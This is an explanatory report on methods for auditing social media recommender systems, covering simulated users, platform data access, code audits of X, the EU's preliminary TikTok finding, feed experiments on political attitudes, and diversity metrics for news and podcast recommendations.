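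Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ARTAI*, propose simulating the users and their viewing instead, which makes very large samples easier. ARTAI, short for Assessing Risk for Trustworthy AI, is a prototype for regulators, auditors and companies. It works in five stages:

1. It analyses real viewing data for patterns. The prototype uses MicroLens, a public dataset of short videos with records of who interacted with them.
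2. Classifiers sort the videos by topic, including topics that aren't harmful in themselves.
3. The auditor defines groups of users, and the software generates artificial viewing histories for them.
4. The artificial users interact with a recommender. In one version they mostly choose whatever is at the top of the list.
5. The software reports what each group was recommended and how this changed over time.

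For the weight-loss scenario, an auditor could create two groups of simulated teenagers with the same interests and add three weight-loss videos to one group's viewing history. Comparing their later feeds would show how much difference those videos made. Ruan and colleagues designed ARTAI for comparisons like this, where the groups differ only slightly, and they hope it will reveal risks before anyone is harmed.

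The ARTAI paper describes the design and reports no findings about the risks of any platform. Unlike auditing with scripted accounts on a live app, ARTAI requires the auditor to supply a recommender. Without TikTok's own recommender, the auditor can only test a substitute, and the results may not apply to TikTok. The results also depend on the rule for how simulated users choose videos, which can be wrong in the same way as a script.

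### Data from users and platforms

Users can donate records of what a platform showed them, for example through a browser extension. These records capture real behaviour, so they can establish that real people are getting long runs of weight-loss videos. But donors are rarely typical users. When the German project DataSkop collected YouTube recommendations around the 2021 federal election, it recruited through public channels and reached some groups much more easily than others. Donors also often can't supply everything that shaped their feed, such as years of viewing history. For this scenario, the auditor would have to recruit children and handle sensitive data about them.

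The platform's own logs are the best source for measuring prevalence, since they cover every user and can show how exposure is distributed. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives regulators access to data they need to check compliance. It also lets researchers vetted through a formal approval process request non-public data to study systemic risks.

Platforms also have results from their own experiments. Twitter kept a control group without its personalised timeline, and its researchers compared this group with other users in seven countries. In six of them, the algorithm boosted mainstream right-wing politics more than left-wing politics. The experiment showed that the algorithm caused the difference, but not which part of the algorithm was responsible.

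*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) describes a more troubling control group, which Bloomberg had uncovered. TikTok withheld a safeguard against repeated exposure to harmful subjects from about 10% of its users. One of them was a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. We can't tell from his death what the safeguard would have changed. Comparing the two groups could show how far it reduced repeated exposure, but an outside researcher would have to request the data.

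In practice, researchers have had difficulty getting access to platform data. In October 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, reached a preliminary view that TikTok and others weren't giving researchers adequate access. That December it fined X €120 million for three breaches, including one concerning researchers' access to data. Even complete logs wouldn't show whether a teenager's health got worse. Meßmer and Degeling therefore suggest combining logs with surveys, which can capture how people experience a feed but can't show what the algorithm did.

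### The audit of X's code

Published code can show how a system is supposed to work, but auditors have rarely been able to use it. A 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits found only one that had inspected source code directly, and it wasn't an audit of a recommender. Bekavac and Mayer's audit of X, published in November 2026, is unusual because it used published code.

X's 2025 release contains about 615,000 lines of code, too many to read from beginning to end. Bekavac and Mayer started from the finished feed and traced each decision back to whatever produced it. They also checked whether the live feed actually uses each piece of code. They then sorted the components by how much an outsider can see:

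| What X released | Example |
|---|---|
| The rule and its settings | Posts older than 48 hours are dropped before scoring |
| The rule without its working settings | 30 weights for predicted actions, all set to zero in the released code |
| Only the request to an outside component | The model that predicts what a user will do |
| Only a name | A list of "evergreen" posts, which can get extra routes into the feed |

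The components that matter most to the ranking were among the hardest to inspect, although X has since published many of its weights.

X's released code includes four filters that can remove posts its language model, Grok, has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. None of them is aimed at content about weight loss or body image. The filters are off by default in the code, so an auditor can't tell from it whether X uses them. X also didn't release the instructions that tell Grok what counts as each type of content. Even with those instructions, an auditor who ran Grok again on the same post might get a different label.

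The audit also found that X's 2023 code multiplied the scores of authors with a paid blue checkmark by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. The 2025 code no longer runs these boosts, but it still tells the ranking model who has the checkmark. Bekavac and Mayer can't say how much this helps. They suggest that researchers request a test in which X scores matched posts with and without the checkmark. Researchers can turn each gap in the code into a specific data request in this way.

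Bekavac and Mayer avoided some false findings by checking which code was live. Thirty-six settings seemed to be missing, but they belonged only to older code that the 2025 feed no longer ran.

The audit can't show how often people see harmful posts, because that depends on what people post and how they behave as well as on the code. Outsiders also can't confirm that X runs the code it published. In January 2026 X published a rewritten version, which Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse.

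### The TikTok case

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the Digital Services Act. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole" effect, much like the weight-loss scenario, in which the feed recommends more of one type of video the more someone interacts with it. The Commission considers this harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults.

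Investigators looked only at videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules. According to Martin, they obtained internal documents and data from the company and examined some 20,000 videos with help from specialists in mental health and system design. One official said the investigators hadn't needed the exact algorithm. The Commission is keeping its test methods secret so platforms can't game them, which also prevents outsiders from checking them.

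The Commission objects to both TikTok's assessment of the risk under Article 34 and its safeguards under Article 35. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examines the company's 2025 risk report and finds gaps in both the assessment and the safeguards. In the report, TikTok acknowledges that repeatedly viewing similar videos can harm wellbeing even when each video follows the rules. But it gives one rating to a broad category that also includes dangerous challenges and spending too long in the app. TikTok rates this category medium-high before safeguards and medium after them, but a reader can't tell how much of either rating comes from repeated recommendations.

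TikTok's main safeguard is "dispersion", which is meant to break up runs of similar videos. TikTok doesn't state in the report how much repetition it allows. To support its lower rating after safeguards, TikTok cites removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. As Isola points out, dispersion deals with videos that don't break the rules, so these removals aren't evidence of whether it works. TikTok could remove twice as many videos without changing the feed of a teenager who sees 40 permitted weight-loss videos a day.

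The Commission says that dispersion is ineffective, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while. It wants TikTok to make its controls easier to find, rely more on what users say they want, and stop using viewing time, one of the main engagement signals, to choose videos.

TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and says it gives users "direct and intuitive control" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). The company responded similarly in February, when the Commission preliminarily objected to infinite scroll and other features it considers addictive.

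TikTok can now examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides whether it broke the law. If the Commission finds a violation, it could fine TikTok up to 6% of its annual worldwide revenue. But Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich* that the Commission would rather have the problem fixed than impose a fine, and that the procedure has no fixed deadline. In a round-up on 30 November, the European Commission (2026) still described the finding as preliminary.

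It is also unclear what TikTok would have to achieve. One official spoke of chains of "hundreds or even thousands of videos", but the Commission has not said publicly how many similar videos would be acceptable. The answer matters to other platforms too, because officials acknowledge that those platforms' feeds also create rabbit holes. A separate proposal, the KIDS Act, would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children.

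### Should there be a fixed threshold?

Critics worry that this kind of auditing gives false reassurance. If nobody has fixed the method or the threshold, a platform can choose a measure on which it looks good. The invented platform above could correctly report a prevalence of 0.5% and an amplification of 0.5 while thousands of teenagers saw 40 harmful videos a day. Meßmer and Degeling call the danger "audit-washing", meaning that platforms use audits to legitimise what they already do. They also worried that the outside auditors might check only whether a platform had carried out a risk assessment, not whether the assessment was any good.

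Yet Meßmer and Degeling don't want a checklist or a single set of performance indicators, because platforms and their risks differ too much. A limit of 10% on weight-loss videos would make little sense for a fitness app, and might be far too lax for a teenager with an eating disorder. Platforms would also have a reason to lower the number by any means available, as with the banned hashtags. A fixed rule works better for some illegal material, such as child abuse images, because no amount is acceptable and platforms can check uploads against databases of known images.

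This is a good argument against one threshold for every service, but not against fixing the method in advance. A regulator could require each platform to publish its scenario, its rule for labelling videos, its baseline and its own limit on repetition before it measures anything. The platform would then have to report results for its most heavily exposed users as well as the average. Outsiders could dispute a limit that seemed too generous, and the platform couldn't switch to a more favourable measure after seeing the results. Meßmer and Degeling already ask for part of this by calling on platforms to disclose the scenarios, hypotheses and metrics behind their assessments.

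The Commission could do the same. It could publish what it counts as a similar video and how long a run of such videos it considers excessive, while keeping secret which test accounts it uses and how they behave. TikTok would then know what its redesigned feed had to achieve, and researchers could check whether the feed achieved it.

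## Measuring effects on users' attitudes

A teenager who sees 40 weight-loss videos a day may come to dislike her body because of them, or she may watch them because she already dislikes it. The most direct way to tell these explanations apart is to randomly assign people to different feeds and later ask everyone the same questions. The best-known experiments of this kind concern American politics.

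### How an experiment measures attitudes

Political researchers often use a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate how warmly they feel towards a group from 0 to 100 degrees. Suppose researchers randomly assign 2,000 users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed. They ask everyone to rate the opposing party before the experiment and again seven weeks later, and get these invented averages:

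| Assigned feed | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 30.0 | 28.5 | −1.5 |
| Chronological | 30.5 | 31.0 | +0.5 |

The change in the chronological group shows how attitudes would have changed without the algorithm, for example because of events in the news. The estimated effect of the algorithm is therefore −1.5 − 0.5, or −2 degrees. Other survey questions use other scales, so researchers usually divide the effect by the standard deviation of the answers. If the standard deviation is 25 degrees, the effect is −0.08 standard deviations, which they can compare with effects on questions about immigration or crime.

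Some participants won't stay on their assigned feed. Excluding them would undo the random assignment, since people who go back to their old feed probably differ from people who don't. Researchers therefore compare everyone by assigned feed, whichever feed they used. This tends to understate the effect. If 80% of the algorithmic group and 20% of the chronological group used the algorithm, use differs by only 60 percentage points between the groups. A difference of −0.08 between the assigned groups would then imply an effect of −0.08 / 0.6, or about −0.13, on people who follow their assignment.

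Dropout is harder to correct. If the algorithm annoys some users so much that they leave the study, those who remain will seem happier with it than the full group would have been. Researchers check whether similar shares left each group. They can also test extreme assumptions. If 5% more people left one group, the researchers remove the highest 5% of answers from the other, then the lowest 5% instead, and see how much the result changes.

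### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report the experiment that found a shift in political opinion among X users. In the summer of 2023, they recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month and randomly assigned them to the algorithmic "For You" feed or the chronological "Following" feed. They paid participants to stay on their assigned feed for about seven weeks. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 4,965 completed the second.

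Before the experiment, 76% of participants were using the algorithm, which is X's default, and 24% were using the chronological feed. The researchers could therefore run two experiments at once, one on switching the algorithm on and the other on switching it off. At the end, the four groups answered as follows:

| Feed before → assigned feed | People | Policy priorities shared with Republicans | Trump investigations unacceptable | Anti-Zelensky sentiment |
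|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological → chronological | 626 | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological → algorithmic | 580 | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Algorithmic → algorithmic | 1,918 | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Algorithmic → chronological | 1,841 | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% |

People who switched the algorithm on gave more conservative answers than people who left it off, and their answers ended up close to those of people who had been using it all along. Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved this index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects compatible with the data) of 0.04 to 0.21.

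Switching the algorithm off moved the index by only 0.02, which was not statistically significant. The switch-off test had three times as many people, so a small sample doesn't explain this result. The published figures imply a confidence interval of about −0.03 to 0.06, which rules out a full reversal of the 0.12 shift.

Neither switch detectably changed people's party identification or their affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than towards the other. Milli and colleagues had found that tweets the algorithm picked made readers feel worse about the other side, but they measured immediate reactions rather than lasting attitudes.

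About 85% of participants said they had stayed on their assigned feed always or most of the time, and correcting for the others made little difference. People who had to switch feeds were just under two percentage points more likely to drop out, but the researchers' tests suggest that this doesn't explain the results. The shift came mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to measure differences between political groups reliably. Democrats' views barely changed.

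### Why switching off may change nothing

During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) ran the switch-off test on Facebook and Instagram in cooperation with Meta, moving consenting users from the default algorithm to a chronological feed. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, they report that these users spent less time on the platforms, saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and saw less uncivil content on Facebook. They detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. According to *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, a Niskanen Center interview with Andrew Guess, the same collaboration also found no change in attitudes when it reduced reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources.

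An algorithm may have affected users' political attitudes even if switching them to a chronological feed for a few months doesn't change those attitudes. Suppose a user joins a platform to follow 50 friends, and in her first year the algorithm recommends ten political activists, whom she also follows. The activists' posts still appear when she switches to the chronological feed, so the experiment compares the algorithm's feed with one that its earlier recommendations helped shape. If her opinions shifted during that first year, there is no particular reason for them to shift back within a few months.

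Gauthier and colleagues found evidence on X for the first part of this explanation. Conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, liberal posts were 3% more likely, and posts from news organisations were 58% less likely. Among people who switched the algorithm on, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account at the end of the study, compared with 8.0% of those who left it off. If those who switched it on had gone back to their chronological feeds, they would have seen 60% more posts by conservative accounts there. People who switched the algorithm off kept following much the same kinds of account as before.

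It is less certain that these accounts keep people's opinions in place. Nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. The researchers infer that the effect lasts by comparing people new to the algorithm with people who already used it, but users of the chronological feed were older, more often white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for hard news. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for these differences, though they acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could also contribute.

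The new followers also look too few to sustain the whole shift of 0.12 standard deviations. If only the extra 3.7% of people who followed a conservative account had shifted, each would have to have moved by about three standard deviations, which isn't plausible. Other people may have added to the conservative accounts they already followed, or a changed opinion may last without more posts to support it.

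Gauthier and colleagues also point to experiments in which people left Facebook altogether, which removed both the algorithm and the accounts they followed. One such experiment, in 2018, reduced political polarisation. This fits their explanation, but participants also lost access to everything else on Facebook.

A platform could test this more cleanly by randomly giving new accounts one feed or the other, then switching half of each group after several months. Until someone does this, the 2020 result supports only the narrower conclusion that long-time users' political attitudes probably won't change much within a few months if they turn off personalisation, as the Digital Services Act entitles them to do on the largest platforms. It is still unknown how the algorithm affected those attitudes beforehand.

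### Moving hostile posts up or down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) varied only users' exposure to hostile political posts, whereas switching between feeds changes many things at once. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X completed the study. A browser extension intercepted each person's "For You" feed, and a language model checked political posts for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four features counted as hostile and made up 10.6% of the average feed.

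For three days the extension left the feed alone. For the next seven it moved hostile posts down in one experiment and added more of them in a separate one, each with its own control group. It also placed short surveys among the posts. The table shows differences from the control groups, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Outcome | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
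| Exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.11 degrees (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 degrees (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth towards the other party, while using X | +3.24 degrees (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 degrees (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger while using X, from 0 to 100 | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), the final version of the paper, summarises the effect on warmth as two points in either direction. Although one experiment changed exposure about four times as much as the other, the effects were similar. Perhaps people respond more to extra hostility than to its absence, but the intervals are too wide to tell.

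About 74% of participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience, so it's unlikely that many gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But participants had to use X in a desktop browser, and the researchers admitted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political. The extension would probably have less effect on someone who uses X for football.

An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre suggests that this experiment affected polarisation, unlike earlier ones, because it changed how much animosity people saw. Changing how much they see from each political side often has little effect. Gauthier and colleagues may have found no effect on polarisation because X's own two feeds differ less in hostility than Piccardi's altered feeds did.

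In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used the same technique for much longer. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to a control group or to one of five altered rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. Some rankings promoted posts likely to appeal to both parties, and another added news from credible sources. Together, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party narrowed by 1.5 degrees.

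Only two of the five rankings had a statistically significant effect on polarisation individually. One promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, and the other added news. All five estimates pointed towards less polarisation, which makes a chance result less likely. The researchers found no significant effect on empathy with the other side, support for partisan violence or knowledge of the news. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

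### The Bluesky experiment

Bluesky, a smaller social network, lets outsiders build their own feeds, so researchers can test their own rankings there instead of altering one they can't inspect. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that 'diversifying' social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* describes an experiment that William Brady and colleagues published in *Nature* in May 2026. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, they randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds. The first ranked posts by predicted engagement, the second showed them in chronological order, and the third, a "diversified" feed, reduced the influence of extreme users who post a lot.

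After the election, people with the engagement feed saw 57.3% more political posts than people with the chronological feed, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026). They also came to think the people in their network were more hostile to the other party. Such a belief about other people can change even if the user's own feelings don't. The engagement feed had no significant effect on what participants posted, liked or shared.

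The diversified feed showed people less toxic content than the engagement feed, and after the election they said they enjoyed Bluesky more. What the drop in toxicity means depends on how the feed worked. If, as Northwestern University reports, the feed lowered the probability of showing toxic posts, the drop was partly built in. Kellogg Insight instead reports that the researchers only reduced the visibility of overamplified accounts and made no decisions about content. The drop would then be a real finding about who posts toxic content.

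The two accounts also conflict over how people with the engagement feed misjudged their network's attitude to toxic posts. They underestimated how much others minded such posts according to Northwestern University, but overestimated it according to Kellogg Insight. Kellogg Insight's version fits better with Brady's explanation that users see toxic posts attract arguments and infer that their network disapproves.

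Bluesky's users lean left, so the results may not carry over to a network where both parties are well represented.

### How large an effect has to be to matter

In *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?*, Costa calls the shifts on X "small but meaningful". If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.12 standard deviations moves a person from the middle of the control group to about the 55th percentile. The effect of 0.027 standard deviations in Stray's experiment moves them to the 51st.

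Researchers often convert such numbers into years to make them more vivid. Affective polarisation in the United States has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year, so Stray and colleagues equate their 1.5 degrees with two and a half years of change, and Piccardi and colleagues equate their effects with three years or more. The comparison is fair, but it makes the effects sound large because polarisation rises slowly. Over four decades this trend adds up to 24 degrees, and 1.5 degrees is about 6% of that.

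Stray and colleagues also cite a review of other attempts to reduce polarisation, which found an average improvement of 5.4 degrees. Most were single sessions, and the review raised doubts about whether their effects lasted and whether they could reach many people. A platform can apply a new ranking to everyone and leave it running, so a smaller effect per person could still add up to a larger total effect.

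An average effect of 0.12 standard deviations could mean that everyone moved by that amount, or that 6% of people moved by two standard deviations and the rest didn't move. The second case would be more worrying if those 6% were already close to violence. Gauthier and colleagues' evidence suggests an uneven effect, since the change in views on the investigations into Trump was concentrated among his more loyal supporters.

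Small shifts can also matter when an outcome is close. Suppose 20% of voters use a platform, and its feed leads 1% of them to switch from one party to the other. That is 0.2% of all voters and changes the margin by 0.4 percentage points, enough to decide a very close election but not most elections. None of these experiments found such a switch. On X, people changed their views on issues without detectably changing their party.

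An evaluator should therefore decide in advance what size of effect would matter, and check that the experiment can detect it. With two equal groups and no earlier answers to compare with, researchers need about 1,100 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.12 standard deviations, and about 17,400 per group for an effect of 0.03. Surveying people beforehand reduces these numbers, but a study that finds "no effect" may still have missed a small one. Gauthier and colleagues' result for partisanship and polarisation implies a confidence interval of about −0.04 to 0.03, which doesn't rule out an effect as small as Stray's.

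The available evidence suggests that feeds can change political attitudes, but nobody has shown that they cause most of the polarisation in American politics. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) go further in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, calling the belief that social media is a primary cause of polarisation a common misperception. The experiments are compatible with their view but can't settle it, because each changes a few people's feeds for a short time while everyone else, including politicians and journalists, behaves as before.

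### How long the effects last and where they apply

Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people the day after a week of altered feeds. The effects on anger and sadness had already disappeared by then, and Beckwith notes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes* that it is unknown whether the effect on warmth lasted. Gauthier and colleagues asked their final questions at the end of the seven weeks, so they also can't say how long the new opinions lasted.

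Stray and colleagues ran the longest of these tests and describe the changes as sustainable. They reason that users adjust to a new ranking within about three months, so a six-month experiment should measure the effect after they have adjusted. But the three-month figure comes from industry experience of how users respond to platform changes, and political attitudes may take longer to settle. The number of respondents also fell from 16,823 in the first survey to 3,739 in the last, although the researchers found no sign that dropout differed between the groups.

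The results from X also reflect a particular period in 2023, when Elon Musk had owned the platform for less than a year and had not yet endorsed Donald Trump. X has since changed its ranking repeatedly. The effect of switching the algorithm on was measured among the minority who had been using the chronological feed, who were not typical users. The seven-week experiment showed that a feed algorithm can change political opinions, but an evaluator who wants to know what X's algorithm does now, or what TikTok's does, would have to run it again.

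## Measuring the diversity of what people see

Anyone measuring diversity first has to decide what should vary, such as party or topic. When Milli and colleagues built feeds from the tweets people most wanted to see, the feeds lost many tweets from the other political side. This made them less diverse by party, but they may have covered as many topics as before.

### Three descriptive measures

The simplest measure is the number of topics in a list. It ignores how much of the list each topic gets, so nine articles on football and one on politics count the same as five of each. Entropy takes the shares into account:

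H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₖ log₂ pₖ)

Each p is one topic's share of the list. Entropy is 0 when every item is on the same topic and highest when all topics have equal shares. Four topics with equal shares give an entropy of 2, and eight give 3.

Intra-list diversity, or ILD, is the average dissimilarity between the items in a list. The evaluator gives every pair of items a distance d, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different, and takes the average. A list of n items has n(n − 1)/2 pairs:

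ILD = (sum of d over all pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Suppose a news app could show a reader either of these invented lists of ten articles:

- List A has three articles about an election debate, three about a football final, two about a rise in interest rates and two about a film festival.
- List B has eight politics articles, each about a different issue, and two sports articles, one about tennis and one about cycling.

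One obvious choice is to treat each newspaper section as a topic, with a distance of 0 between articles in the same section and 1 between all others. List A then has four topics with shares of 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%, and an entropy of 1.97. Eight of its 45 pairs share a section, so its ILD is 37/45, or 0.82. But the evaluator could just as well treat each news story as a topic:

| Measure | List A | List B |
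|---|---|---|
| Number of sections | 4 | 2 |
| Entropy by section | 1.97 | 0.72 |
| ILD by section | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| Number of stories | 4 | 10 |
| Entropy by story | 1.97 | 3.32 |
| ILD by story | 0.82 | 1.00 |

List A is more diverse by section and list B is more diverse by story, on all three measures.

The choice of distance can also reverse the result, and nothing in the data shows which distance is right. An article about housing and one about defence are both politics but differ in subject, so the evaluator might give different stories in the same section a distance of 0.5. List B's ILD is then 0.68, still below list A's 0.82. With a distance of 0.8, list B's ILD is 0.87, which is higher than list A's.

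Comparing the words in the articles requires no categories, but it may barely distinguish one list from another. *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2024) measured ILD this way for four neural news recommenders. All four scored between 0.98 and 0.99, because news articles rarely share much vocabulary.

### What is the diversity for?

None of these measures would detect it if all eight politics articles in list B quoted only government ministers. *Recommenders with a mission* (2020) describes a gap between computer scientists, who often define diversity through technical measures such as ILD, and scholars who want it to serve democracy. At a workshop described in Schjøtt Hansen and Helberger's *Measuring the success of Recommender Systems for Media*, European media organisations complained that existing benchmarks focus on clicks or treat diversity simplistically. They also found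 their editorial values hard to turn into metrics.

Vrijenhoek's team calls a news recommender normatively diverse if it informs people and helps them play their part in a democracy. The requirements depend on one's view of democracy, so the team uses four models described by Natali Helberger, a scholar of information law. A football fan reading the news just before parliament votes on a rent law can serve as an example.

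In the liberal model, readers know best what is good for them, so the fan gets football. In the participatory model, citizens should share a common agenda, so the fan and everyone else also get the rent law, explained at a level that suits each reader. In the deliberative model, landlords' and tenants' arguments should get equal space, in a calm tone. In the critical model, people who are seldom heard, such as tenants facing eviction, should get more space, and articles that stir readers to act are welcome.

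RADio, short for Rank-Aware Divergence Metrics to Measure Normative Diversity, turns these aims into five measures. Each compares the mix of articles in a reader's list with some other mix:

| Measure | What it compares | With what | What the models ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Topics, or reading difficulty | What this reader has read before | Liberal: a close match on both. Participatory: a close match on difficulty only |
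| Fragmentation | News stories | Other readers' lists | Participatory and deliberative: a close match. Liberal: large differences are fine |
| Activation | Strength of emotion | All available articles | Deliberative: a calm tone. Critical: an emotional tone |
| Representation | Viewpoints, such as parties mentioned | All available articles | Participatory: in proportion. Deliberative: equal shares. Critical: most space for the rarest views |
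| Alternative voices | Whether the people mentioned belong to a minority | All available articles | Participatory: some. Critical: many |

A feed can therefore be excellent under one model and poor under another. Vrijenhoek and colleagues say that none of the four models is inherently better than the others, and that each news organisation has to choose.

### Working out a RADio score

Suppose half of the available articles feature the government and half feature the opposition. A reader gets four articles, with two about the government ranked above two about the opposition. By a simple count, the reader's articles match the balance of the available ones perfectly.

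But people are less likely to see items further down a list, so RADio weights each article by 1 divided by its rank, which gives weights of 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.25. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the four articles 48%, 24%, 16% and 12% of the total, so the government gets 72% and the opposition 28%.

RADio then calculates the distance between the two mixes. In the version the team prefers, this is the square root of a quantity called the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

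D = √(H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q))

H is the entropy defined earlier, P is the mix in the comparison set (50/50), Q is the weighted mix in the list (72/28), and M is the average of the two (61/39). The score is therefore √(0.965 − 0.500 − 0.428), or 0.19. It is 0 when the mixes are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. If the editor puts one government article first and the other last, the weighted mix becomes 60/40 and the score falls to 0.09.

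The score doesn't show which side a list favours. It would also be 0.19 if the opposition had the top two places. This is a serious problem for the critical model, where the goal is high divergence on alternative voices. If minorities make up 20% of the people in the available articles, a list that leaves them out scores 0.33, and so does a list that gives them 57% of the weight. *D-RDW* (2025), which tests a recommender designed to produce more diverse lists, aims for large divergence because the articles in its dataset don't mention the parties equally often. But a list can also diverge by making that imbalance worse. An evaluator should publish the shares as well as the score.

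The score also doesn't show whether the comparison set is biased. If a newspaper never interviews tenants, its recommendations can match its archive perfectly and still leave tenants out. Vrijenhoek's team suggests comparing the list with competitors' output or with official statistics, such as the parties' shares in government. The formula treats all categories as equally different, so replacing one left-wing party with another counts as much as replacing it with a far-right one.

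The team tested RADio on 2019 data from Microsoft's MSN News. The four neural recommenders scored between 0.12 and 0.14 on representation, and a random selection scored 0.26. The random selection also scored highest on alternative voices. Judged only by these scores, it would suit the critical model best, although it wasn't designed to promote anyone's views. The random lists didn't score 0 because short lists can differ from the available articles by chance, especially since the first of ten articles carries a third of the weight. However, this doesn't explain why they diverged more than the other lists.

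The labels behind these scores were also crude. The software counted people as minority voices if it couldn't match their names to a Wikipedia page. This rule would include an unknown landlord but exclude a famous campaigner for minority rights. The researchers call the approach "largely oversimplified" and recommend that editors help check such labels.

### One listener and all listeners

Most of these measures describe one person's list. A recommender can narrow what each person consumes while making people more different from each other, as a 2019 experiment at Spotify showed. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) describes the experiment, which covered 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on Spotify. For two weeks, each user saw a shelf of ten suggested podcasts. One group got the podcasts most popular with people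 of their age, gender and country, while the other got suggestions based mainly on the music they listened to.

Personalisation on Spotify raised the average number of podcasts played by 28.9%. Among people who played at least one podcast, entropy across Spotify's 13 podcast categories was 11.5% lower in the personalised group.

That second figure isn't a causal estimate, because the personalised shelf led more people to try a podcast, and these newcomers may have had narrower tastes anyway. Among people who would have listened with either shelf, the researchers estimated that entropy fell by 0.070, so newcomers don't explain the whole drop. Some of it may come from how Spotify labelled its podcasts. A podcast with three category tags counted as one-third of a play in each, so someone who played only that podcast seemed to have varied tastes.

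Meanwhile, listeners grew further apart. Holtz's team measured how much each person's mix of categories differed from the average mix, and this rose by 6%, from 0.710 to 0.753. The paper calls this an increase in "aggregate diversity", but it isn't the same as collective diversity, which is how evenly everyone's consumption together is spread over what is available. An invented example with four listeners and four categories shows the difference, using entropy for the first two measures:

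| What the four listeners play | Individual diversity | Collective diversity | Differences between listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| All play only comedy | 0 | 0 | None |
| Each plays a different category | 0 | 2 | Large |
| All play all four categories equally | 2 | 2 | None |

Moving from the third row to the second would narrow the range of what each listener hears and leave listeners with less in common, while collective diversity stayed the same. This change would fit the liberal model of democracy better than the participatory model, because only the participatory model requires people to share some of what they see and hear.

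Personalisation also affected listening elsewhere in the app. Plays that began outside the home screen, where both groups saw the same suggestions, rose by 10.5%, and their entropy was 3.3% lower. So people may have started to look for narrower content themselves. Holtz and colleagues warn against generalising from one algorithm, and they contrast their findings with an experiment by Lee and Hosanagar, which measured diversity in product sales rather than in categories of content. In that experiment, recommendations lowered aggregate diversity and either raised individual diversity or left it unchanged.

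### What people see and what they read

Spotify measured the diversity of what people played, but news researchers often measure the diversity of what an app recommends, and the two can differ greatly. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, compared them using six months of logs from a mobile news app. The largest category made up 37% of recommended articles but 69% of clicks. Entropy, scaled so that 1 means an even spread over categories, was 0.84 for recommendations and 0.54 for clicks.

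A reader's clicks can have lower entropy than their recommendations even if the reader isn't rejecting variety, because people click on far fewer articles than an app recommends and small samples look less diverse. Someone who clicks once has an entropy of 0, however broad their interests. To correct for this, Park repeatedly drew a random sample from each reader's recommendations, equal in size to their number of clicks. Before the correction, the average gap in entropy between a reader's recommendations and clicks was 0.29. With equal samples, it was only 0.03 among readers with at least five clicks, and close to zero among those with at least ten.

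Some narrowing remained in a group of 251 readers with enough data, whose clicks were more concentrated in a few categories than an equal number of recommendations. But readers hadn't necessarily turned the recommendations down, because the logs don't show whether they saw the recommended list. Only 11% of the clicks that Park could check were on articles in that day's list, and about two-thirds of all clicks came from the app's headline areas. Evaluating only the recommended list would therefore miss most of how people found their news.

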